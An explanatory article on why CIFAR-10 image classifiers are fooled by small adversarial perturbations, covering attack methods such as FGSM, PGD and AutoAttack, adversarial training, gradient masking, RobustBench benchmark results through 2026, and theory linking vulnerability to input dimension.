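# Why CIFAR-10 image classifiers are easily fooled by small perturbations

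## The dataset, the attack and the two accuracies

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. It is among the most widely used test sets for image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. A neural network with ordinary training labels about 95% of the test photographs correctly. An attacker who knows the network can reduce this accuracy to zero by shifting the colour values in each photograph by at most 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers assume that such a small change leaves the correct label the same. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. Researchers have known about adversarial examples since 2013 and have proposed several explanations for them, which they have often tested on CIFAR-10.

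### Ten classes of tiny photographs

The photographs come from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection that researchers at MIT and New York University built by searching the web for every non-abstract English noun in the lexical database WordNet and shrinking the results to 32 × 32 pixels. Each picture's search term served as a rough label, which was often wrong. *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images* (Krizhevsky, 2009) describes how a group at the University of Toronto produced better labels, with funding from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, after which CIFAR-10 is named. The group paid students by the hour to go through the search results for one class at a time, including results for narrower terms (such as cargo ship, ocean liner and frigate for ships), and remove pictures that did not belong. The students kept a picture if the class name was a likely answer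 to what it showed, if it looked like a photograph, and if it had a single prominent object. Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were allowed. The students were told that wrongly including a picture was worse than wrongly excluding one. The researchers then checked every label themselves and removed near-duplicates. Some errors surely remain, but mislabelled test pictures cannot explain why accuracy falls to zero under attack.

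*The CIFAR-10 dataset*, Krizhevsky's home page for the collection, lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images, for a total of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks, which could be considered either automobiles or trucks, are in neither class. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, all whole numbers from 0 to 255. The input dimension is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072.

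According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, the creators of CIFAR-10 intended it for evaluating generative models, and others later adopted it as a classification benchmark. Classifiers now have little room to improve on its ordinary images. Krizhevsky's page reports an error rate of 18% for an early convolutional network, or 11% with altered copies of the training images added. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 99.50% accuracy for the best ordinary classifier, an error rate of 0.50%.

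Robustness researchers took up CIFAR-10 partly because its tiny images keep the computation manageable. The main defence requires a fresh attack on every training image at every pass, which multiplies the computation several times over. The dataset also proved harder to defend than simpler data. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained networks to resist attack. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, still classified more than 89% of attacked images correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network managed 46%, even though the attacker's changes to the digits could be almost ten times as large. The team released its code and invited other researchers to break both networks.

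After that, researchers kept using CIFAR-10 largely out of habit. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) recount in *RobustBench* that it became common to try new attacks on a couple of public networks, including Mądry's. They introduced RobustBench, a public leaderboard with fixed rules. Bunzel counted 98 robust models on its main CIFAR-10 list, against 38 for the related 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 and 30 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), which studies why forms of the defence that need less computation sometimes collapse during training, still runs its experiments on CIFAR-10 with the usual 8/255 limit.

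### From the first attacks to a fixed budget

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples". They worked with MNIST, ImageNet and images from YouTube, and not yet with CIFAR-10. For an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values and a wrong label $l$ of their choosing, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

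$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l \ \text{ and } \ x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid image. They could solve the problem only approximately, but they found a nearly invisible change for every image they tried, on every network.

Random noise did far less harm than changes aimed at a classifier. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right, while targeted changes of about 0.06 reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%. The targeted changes also carried over between networks. Examples built against a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate in another network with layers of 100 units, while somewhat larger random noise caused no errors in that second network. The accidents of a single training run therefore cannot be the only cause.

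Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, on the theory that networks behave almost linearly near an image. In an early test on CIFAR-10, their convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the attacked test images and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. The attack could change each pixel value by 0.1, but they had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the result is not directly comparable with later ones.

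To compare results at all, researchers need an agreed limit on the attacker. This limit is the perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$: the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Two norms dominate. For a change $\delta$ with entries $\delta_i$,

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues set the budgets at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

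Under the ℓ∞ budget a colour value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values may move at once. If every one of them moves the full distance, the change has a Euclidean length of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 55.43\times 0.03137\approx 1.74,$$

about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can shift only about 254 of the values by 8/255, or else all of them by about 2.3/255. In exchange, that attacker may spend everything in one place and move a single value by half the scale, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Neither budget contains the other. Most of the CIFAR-10 literature uses ℓ∞.

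Croce and colleagues took both numbers from earlier researchers, who intended that no permitted change would alter a picture's true label. This assumes that people would still label the changed picture the same way. Croce and colleagues also assume a white-box attacker, who knows everything about the network, including its weights. They acknowledge that withstanding these small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since a real attacker could instead rotate a picture or alter its colours.

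### One step, then many

Training a network means lowering a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, a number that is high when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a low probability to the correct label $y$ of image $x$. Training adjusts the weights and leaves the images alone. The attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and adjusting the image so that the loss goes up. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, the fast gradient sign method, is

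$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each of the 3,072 values, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down. If the loss were exactly linear in the image, no other change within the ℓ∞ budget could raise it more.

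The loss of a real network bends, and a long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many short steps and works out the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big).$$

In this formula, $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal S$ is the set of permitted changes. The projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge of that range. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10 they train with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale.

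Take three colour values partway through such an attack, with made-up gradients:

| Original value | Permitted range | Value now | Gradient | After a step of 2 | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 112 to 128 | 127 | +0.003 | 129 | 128 |
| 64 | 56 to 72 | 60 | −0.410 | 58 | 58 |
| 253 | 245 to 255 | 254 | +0.020 | 256 | 255 |

The second gradient is more than a hundred times the size of the first, but the attacker moves both values by 2. This takes the first value past its budget, so the attacker sets it back to 128. The second is still within its budget. The third stops at 255, the highest colour value the image file can hold. The attacker then computes a new gradient at (128, 58, 255) and repeats the step.

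PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst permitted change. Mądry and colleagues checked how much it might be missing by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They acknowledged that the permitted set could still contain an isolated point with a much higher loss.

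### Training against the attack

The same formulas give the main defence. Adversarial training means training on images that are under fresh attack at each step, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation finds the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation finds weights that keep the loss under those changes low, on average over images and their labels. In practice, the trainer runs PGD on each image in a batch and updates the weights using the attacked images as training data. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, implies that the gradient at the worst-case image gives a valid direction for lowering the outer loss. Its conditions do not strictly hold here, because the networks' loss is not differentiable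 everywhere and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

Goodfellow and colleagues had already tried a form of adversarial training that needed less computation, averaging the ordinary loss with the loss on one-step examples. It worked on MNIST against the one-step attack. But when Mądry and colleagues trained only on one-step examples with large perturbations, the network overfitted to that narrow set of images and had no resistance to PGD. Robustness is therefore hard to measure, because a defence that works well against the attack used in training may give no protection against another.

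### Two accuracies and a gap

Standard accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a model classifies correctly. Many papers call it clean or natural accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Writing $f(x)$ for the label the model gives, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, robust accuracy on $n$ test images is

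$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta\in\mathcal S}\ \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big].$$

An image counts as an error in robust accuracy if any permitted change makes the model misclassify it. Since making no change is also permitted, robust accuracy can never exceed standard accuracy. The robustness gap is the difference between the same model's standard and robust accuracy.

Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable in general, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images the network still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the network on some of those images. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network shows how much the choice of attack can matter. Its standard accuracy was 87.3%, which fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. RobustBench, which uses a fixed ensemble of four attacks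 called AutoAttack, lists the network's robust accuracy as 44.04%.

The last entry on the same leaderboard is a WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers and a width factor of 10, trained in the ordinary way with no defence. Its standard accuracy is 94.78%, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 is 0.0%.

The network classifies 9,478 of the 10,000 test images correctly, and AutoAttack finds a change to every one of those that makes the network misclassify it. The software package that Croce and colleagues distribute gives the robust accuracy as 0.00%, and it would have been 0.01% if one image had withstood the attack. Random guessing among the ten classes would score about 10%. An attack usually gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but robust accuracy cannot be lower than zero, so this estimate is exact and the robustness gap is the full 94.78 points.

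On a separate RobustBench list, which covers common corruptions such as fog and noise, the network has an average accuracy of 73.46%. These corruptions are plainly visible, but they aren't designed to fool the network. A small change can fool it when an attacker uses its gradients to choose the direction of the change, and such a direction exists for every test image the network classifies correctly.

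Several causes could produce this result, possibly in combination. An attacker can slightly change each of the 3,072 input values, and these changes may add up to a large effect. Images of different classes may lie close together or be distributed in a way that makes them hard to classify robustly. Ordinary training may lead networks to rely on features that predict the label well but that an attacker can reverse with the permitted changes. The 50,000 training images may be too few to learn a robust rule, or the usual networks may be too small to represent one. The test may also be flawed if some permitted changes alter what a picture shows.

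## Benchmark results for robust and standard accuracy, 2018 to 2026

Between 2018 and 2024, the best verified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to about 74%, and the gap between standard and robust accuracy shrank from 43 points to 20. These robust accuracies are upper bounds, because a stronger attack could fool the network on more images. Researchers have claimed higher figures for many other defences, but a good number of those claims did not hold up under stronger attacks.

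### Why a failed attack proves little

A defence fails if even one attack works, so a defender would have to rule out every possible attack to show that it holds. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made this point in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* after examining nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, which hides useful gradients from the attacker. Images that fool such a network still exist, but PGD cannot find them by following the gradient.

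Athalye and colleagues found three ways this happens. Some defences pass the image through a step that has no useful derivative, such as rounding each colour value to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a value almost never changes the rounded result, so the gradient is zero and PGD stops changing the image. Other defences add randomness, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it. A third group runs the image through a very long computation, where the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control.

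They had an answer to each. Suppose a defence applies a step $g$ that leaves the image nearly unchanged, so that $g(x)\approx x$, before the classifier $f$. The attacker runs the whole network as usual, but computes the gradient as if $g$ were not there:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat x}\;\approx\;\nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat x)} .$$

This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example. The method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For defences that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. For defences that involve a very long computation, the attacker rewrites the image in terms of another variable so that the gradient no longer has to pass through that computation.

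Athalye and colleagues used these methods to break six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 7.9/255), the four affected networks kept accuracies of 0%, 0%, 5% and 9%. Mądry's adversarially trained network kept 47%, and the team saw no sign of gradient masking in it.

They also listed five checks for gradient masking. If a network's gradients are informative, many small steps should work better than one large step, and an attacker who knows the weights should do better than one who sees only the outputs. A larger budget should produce more errors, and an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Other researchers began to treat a network that passed all five checks as free of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation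 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warned that a defence can pass them and still mask its gradients.

### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no manual tuning. They traced many of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and the loss it maximizes.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped rising, it halves the step size and resumes from the image with the highest loss so far. The search therefore starts wide and becomes more local.

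The trouble with the loss takes a little algebra. A classifier gives each class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, has the gradient

$$\nabla_x L=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i-\nabla_x z_y\big).$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct label $y$, then $p_y$ is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term nearly vanishes. The computer may then round the gradient to exactly zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can produce this effect in any network without changing a single one of its answers. Croce and Hein therefore added a loss that ignores the scale of the scores, the difference of logits ratio:

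$$\mathrm{DLR}=\frac{w-z_y}{s_1-s_3},$$

where $w$ is the highest score among the wrong classes, and $s_1$ and $s_3$ are the largest and third-largest of all the scores. Suppose the top three scores are 10, 7 and 4, and the top one belongs to the correct class. The DLR loss is −3/6 = −0.5, and the correct class has a probability of about 0.95 if the other classes are negligible. Now multiply the scores by 100. The runner-up's probability drops to about $10^{-130}$, which ordinary single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, but the DLR loss is still −0.5.

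The four attacks in AutoAttack work as follows:

- **APGD with cross-entropy** raises the usual loss and accepts any wrong answer.
- **APGD with the DLR loss** aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 is all of them. It catches networks whose extreme scores wipe out the cross-entropy gradient.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that carries the image across the boundary between the correct class and a target class. It uses the gradients of the scores themselves, and it can succeed on some networks that mask the gradient of the loss.
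- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and so can expose a network whose gradients are useless.

Each attack runs only on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. Croce and Hein also ran each attack separately. The table gives the remaining accuracy, in per cent, for Mądry's network and three defences from 2019 and 2020: one that controls the network's level sets, one that regularises its Jacobian (the matrix of its derivatives), and k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer.

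| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Level sets | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 | 15.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

The level-sets network has a standard accuracy of 81.30%, and APGD with cross-entropy barely reduced it. The network's gradient was zero at almost every pixel value, and dividing its scores by a constant was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective. Against k-Winners-Take-All, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was more effective than either version of APGD. On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks gave robust accuracies within half a percentage point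 of each other.

Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks on several datasets. For all but one, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The reduction was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for 8 of those. APGD with the DLR loss was the most reliable single attack, never more than 12 points behind the best of AutoAttack's four attacks, while APGD with cross-entropy was once 89 points behind. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not a definitive one.

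### RobustBench's entry rules

Croce and colleagues limited the RobustBench leaderboard to networks on which AutoAttack usually works. A network must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust, and no standard attack handles them reliably. The rules may therefore exclude a good but unusual defence, which Croce and colleagues accepted in order to get trustworthy results.

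Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained weights with the maintainers, who rerun the evaluation. The maintainers can temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark it as unverified.

AutoAttack flags a result when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. The k-Winners-Take-All network prompted this check, which automates one of Athalye's warning signs. The network's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%. Croce and colleagues measured 18.50% when Square Attack used one random start and 7.40% when it used 30.

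RobustBench lists results like this in a separate column, best known robust accuracy, which gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced. It ranks its CIFAR-10 entries by this column. The best known figure is often only slightly lower than the AutoAttack figure. Gowal and colleagues' 2020 network, for instance, has 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack and a best known robust accuracy of 65.87%, a difference of one test image.

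### Six milestones

Adversarial training produced all the main advances on the CIFAR-10 list. TRADES (2019) followed Mądry's network and changed the training loss to balance standard against robust accuracy. Carmon and colleagues (2019) then trained on additional images, and Gowal and colleagues (2020), Wang and colleagues (2023) and Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) used both additional images and larger networks. The robust accuracies below are RobustBench's best known figures. The last column shows the share of correctly classified images that an attacker can turn into errors, which is the gap between standard and robust accuracy divided by standard accuracy.

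| Network | Architecture | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap (points) | Share turned into errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 94.78 | 100% |
| Mądry | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.10 | 49% |
| TRADES | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 31.84 | 37% |
| Carmon | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.16 | 34% |
| Gowal | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.23 | 28% |
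| Wang | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56 | 24% |
| Bartoldson | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 19.97 | 21% |

The budget is 8/255 except for TRADES, which has a slightly smaller one of 0.031.

Robust accuracy rose by 29.7 points and standard accuracy by 6.5 points from Mądry's network to Bartoldson's. Almost 22 points of the robust gain came by October 2020, and fewer than 8 came in the next four years. The best of these networks still misclassifies about one in five of the images it would get right without a perturbation.

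The gap between standard and robust accuracy is a poor measure of quality alone, since it can be small because both accuracies are low. One small five-layer network on the list has a gap of about 12 points, with a standard accuracy of 44.73% and a measured robust accuracy of 32.64%. Unusually, its developers can also prove that it classifies at least 32.24% of the test images correctly under every permitted change, so its true robust accuracy is between 32.24% and 32.64%.

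The larger networks have no such proofs. Their figures are supported by different strong attacks giving nearly the same result. Croce and colleagues reported that the results of the two best attacks on Mądry's network differed by 0.03 points, after researchers had targeted it for years. A new kind of attack could still lower these numbers, but existing kinds seem unlikely to lower them much further.

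### Scores that fell under adaptive attack

AutoAttack scores are less reliable for defences that add a component to a network. Several of these defences scored well on AutoAttack but had much lower accuracy under an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) added a filter to adversarially trained networks. They measured the mean and standard deviation of each channel's activations over the training set. The filter replaces any activation close to the mean with the mean itself. This raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson's network from 73.71% to 75.28%, an apparent record. However, the filter's output is constant near the mean, so its derivative there is zero, which blocks the attacker's gradient.

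Amini and colleagues acknowledged this masking and tested for it on a small network, a ResNet-18. The filter still raised accuracy against Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also wrote an adaptive attack that avoided changes the filter would absorb. Against this attack, accuracy was 53.56% with the filter and 51.56% without it, so they concluded that the improvement was mostly real.

The filter probably didn't make either network more robust, since its apparent gain disappeared once the attacker had a usable gradient. RobustBench now gives 73.10% as the best known figure for the first filtered network, from the two APGD attacks combined with BPDA, which is lower than the 73.71% for the network without the filter. In the second network, the filter raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but accuracy fell to 68.94% when the attacker had a usable gradient.

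In a more severe case on the same leaderboard, another team added a block that solves a differential equation to a 2021 network with a robust accuracy of 66.56%. The combination's robust accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but it fell to 64.20% when the evaluation also included adversarial examples built against the original network.

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) proposed a defence that could have been a real departure because it did not need adversarial training. It stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, makes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which keeps roughly the third-highest score for each class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan claimed a robust accuracy of 72%. Perturbations optimised against the network also looked like the class they aimed for, as researchers had previously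 seen with robust networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the released code and got a standard accuracy of 88.9%. They attacked 100 test images at 8/255, repeating each attack ten times because the defence is random:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
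| and built against a version that averages the predictions | 32.6% |
| and with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| and with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |

Using the stronger of this attack and an APGD version on each image reduced robust accuracy to 10.9%. The largest single drop came from replacing CrossMax with a plain average while building the attack, which shows how much CrossMax had been masking the model's vulnerability. All the attack techniques were already known. Zhang and colleagues remarked that attacks had eventually broken every empirical defence of this sort except those based on adversarial training.

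The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report gave incorrect results because a bug let their attack make changes ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort, one of the defence's creators, found the error. The corrected attack still breaks the defence, but the error shows that a low robust accuracy can be wrong too. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

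RobustBench would have excluded this defence for its randomness, but the benchmark's three restrictions would not obviously exclude the one that *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines. That defence gives the network twenty outputs, one for each real class and one for a matching dummy class. Training steers attacked images of frogs towards "dummy frog", which the classifier then reports as "frog". A standard attack such as AutoAttack has usable gradients here but optimises the wrong objective. It lowers the score of the true class and stops making useful progress once the dummy class wins, although the final answer is still correct. Yu and colleagues attacked the true class and its dummy together, which forces the image into a different real class. The measured robust accuracy of a leading defence of this type fell from 58.61% to 29.52%.

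### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newest entries on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list date from 2024, so later scores come from teams that ran AutoAttack themselves. Wu, Song and colleagues reported a higher score than Bartoldson's in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). They used a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and relates every patch to all the others, and trained it with TRADES on the CIFAR-10 training set and 50 million synthetic images. Their largest network reached 95.76% standard accuracy and 74.97% robust accuracy at 8/255, a gap of 20.79 points.

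They compared this 74.97% with an earlier leader's 71.07%, not with Bartoldson's 73.71%, which it exceeds by 1.26 points, or 126 test images. The figure is plausible because a vision transformer with adversarial training has none of the added components that made AutoAttack unreliable in the cases above. But RobustBench has not independently rerun the evaluation, as it does for its entries, and 73.71% remains the highest robust accuracy on its leaderboard. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks Bartoldson's network first.

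Small differences in procedure matter when the leading models' scores are this close. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out the FAB attack, and the resulting scores are about half a point higher than RobustBench's, a difference equal to 40% of the vision transformer's lead.

AutoAttack is still in general use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) describes it as the current standard tool, and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* uses it for its November results. In those results, a ResNet-18 trained with a low-compute form of adversarial training averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack over four runs, higher than Mądry's much larger network reached in 2018. FAB and Square Attack found nothing that the two APGD attacks had missed, as expected if the network does not mask its gradients.

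*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews recent work that found weaknesses in evaluation. One team built an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. Another showed that defences which use a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to clean the image collapse when the attacker computes the gradients correctly. A third found that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. This does not seem to undermine the TRADES milestone. In Croce and Hein's tests, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left that network with 59.43% accuracy, well above the 53.10% left by the best gradient attack.

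A network's robust accuracy also applies only to the kind of perturbation used in the test. Talluri recounts an experiment with 16 models, 9 types of attack and 20 attack strengths. When the attacker could choose the worst combination of attack type and strength for each model, accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

### The ℓ2 budget and CIFAR-100

Wang's and Wu's teams each trained networks of a single design for three tests, which makes the tests easier to compare. Wang's figures come from RobustBench's CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 lists and, for ℓ2, from Amini and colleagues.

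| Test | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wang | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% | 20.79 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Wang | 95.54% | 84.97% | 10.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Wu and colleagues | 97.00% | 86.06% | 10.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wang | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% | 38.38 |

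The gap between standard and robust accuracy is about half as large under the ℓ2 budget as under the ℓ∞ budget, at least partly because the ℓ2 budget permits less damage. Amini and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 only against ℓ∞ attacks, yet its accuracy against APGD was 59.98% under the ℓ2 budget and 49.12% under the ℓ∞ budget. Bunzel lists a higher ℓ2 score of 87.28% for a MeanSparse network, but that score was measured with AutoAttack, which overestimated the robustness of the same filter under the ℓ∞ budget.

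On CIFAR-100, the attacker has 99 wrong labels to aim for instead of nine, and the gap between standard and robust accuracy for Wang's network is 10 points wider than on CIFAR-10. An attacker can turn 43% of the network's correct answers into errors, compared with 24% on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse at first seemed to help here as well, raising accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.78%, but APGD with BPDA reduced it to 42.25%. The vision transformer's standard accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 7.2 points higher than that of Wang's network, but its robust accuracy is only 1.4 points higher, so its gap is almost 6 points wider.

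## Proofs about input dimension, and their tests

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers an attacker can change, and an early explanation of adversarial examples was that many tiny changes add up to a large one. Theorists have since proved several results about input dimension, some for neural networks as people usually build them and others for every possible classifier. If the assumptions behind the second kind held for CIFAR-10, no amount of extra data or better training could close the robustness gap.

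### Many small changes to one score

Goodfellow and colleagues began with a classifier that has no hidden layers. It multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results, and chooses between two classes according to whether the total is positive. An attacker who wants a higher score, and who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, should raise every value that has a positive weight and lower every value that has a negative one. The score then rises by

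$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i| = \varepsilon\, n\, m,$$

where $n$ is the input dimension and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The budget stays the same however many inputs there are, but the shift in the score grows with their number.

Suppose that each of the 3,072 weights is +1 or −1 and the budget is 8/255. Changing one value by the full budget moves the score by only 0.031, but an attack that changes every value in the direction that raises the score moves it by 3,072 × 0.03137 ≈ 96.4. If a coin flip instead decides whether each value goes up or down by 8/255, most of the changes cancel out, and the shift in the score has mean zero and standard deviation √3,072 × 0.03137 ≈ 1.74. The attack is about 55 times as strong as typical random noise, although the two changes have the same size in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms.

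This explains why the random noise in Szegedy's experiments did so little harm and why training on noisy images hardly helps. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on digits with random changes as large as the attacker's. The one-step attack still fooled it on 86.2% of test images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary network and 17.9% for one trained on attacked images. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong under attack, so adversarial examples don't require a deep or complicated model.

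The argument gives the size of the shift but not the margin it has to overcome. A shift of 96 does not change the classification of an image with a score of 500. The margin can also grow with the number of inputs. For example, copying every pixel into a 2 × 2 block and reusing the weights makes both the score and the attacker's shift four times as large. A high input dimension therefore makes a linear classifier vulnerable only if much of its weight falls on values that differ little between the classes.

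Goodfellow and colleagues extended the explanation to deep networks, whose designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) called this explanation "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation's assumption that a network is linear around an image. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and the path from an image to its attacked version crossed many of them. Paths in the direction of the one-step attack crossed more pieces than paths in random directions.

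That result rules out exact linearity, but a function with many slight bends can still be nearly linear. The one-step attack treats the loss as linear, and on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network it lowered accuracy about three quarters as much as twenty steps of PGD did.

### The square-root law

The shift grows in proportion to $n$ only if the weights keep their size as the number of inputs grows. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that in practice they shrink. Before training, software sets the weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs that each unit receives. This keeps signals at about the same strength from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt n$, and the attacker's shift is

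$$\varepsilon \times n\times\frac{1}{\sqrt n}=\varepsilon\sqrt n .$$

The scores themselves keep about the same spread whatever the input dimension, so here the shift does grow relative to the margin.

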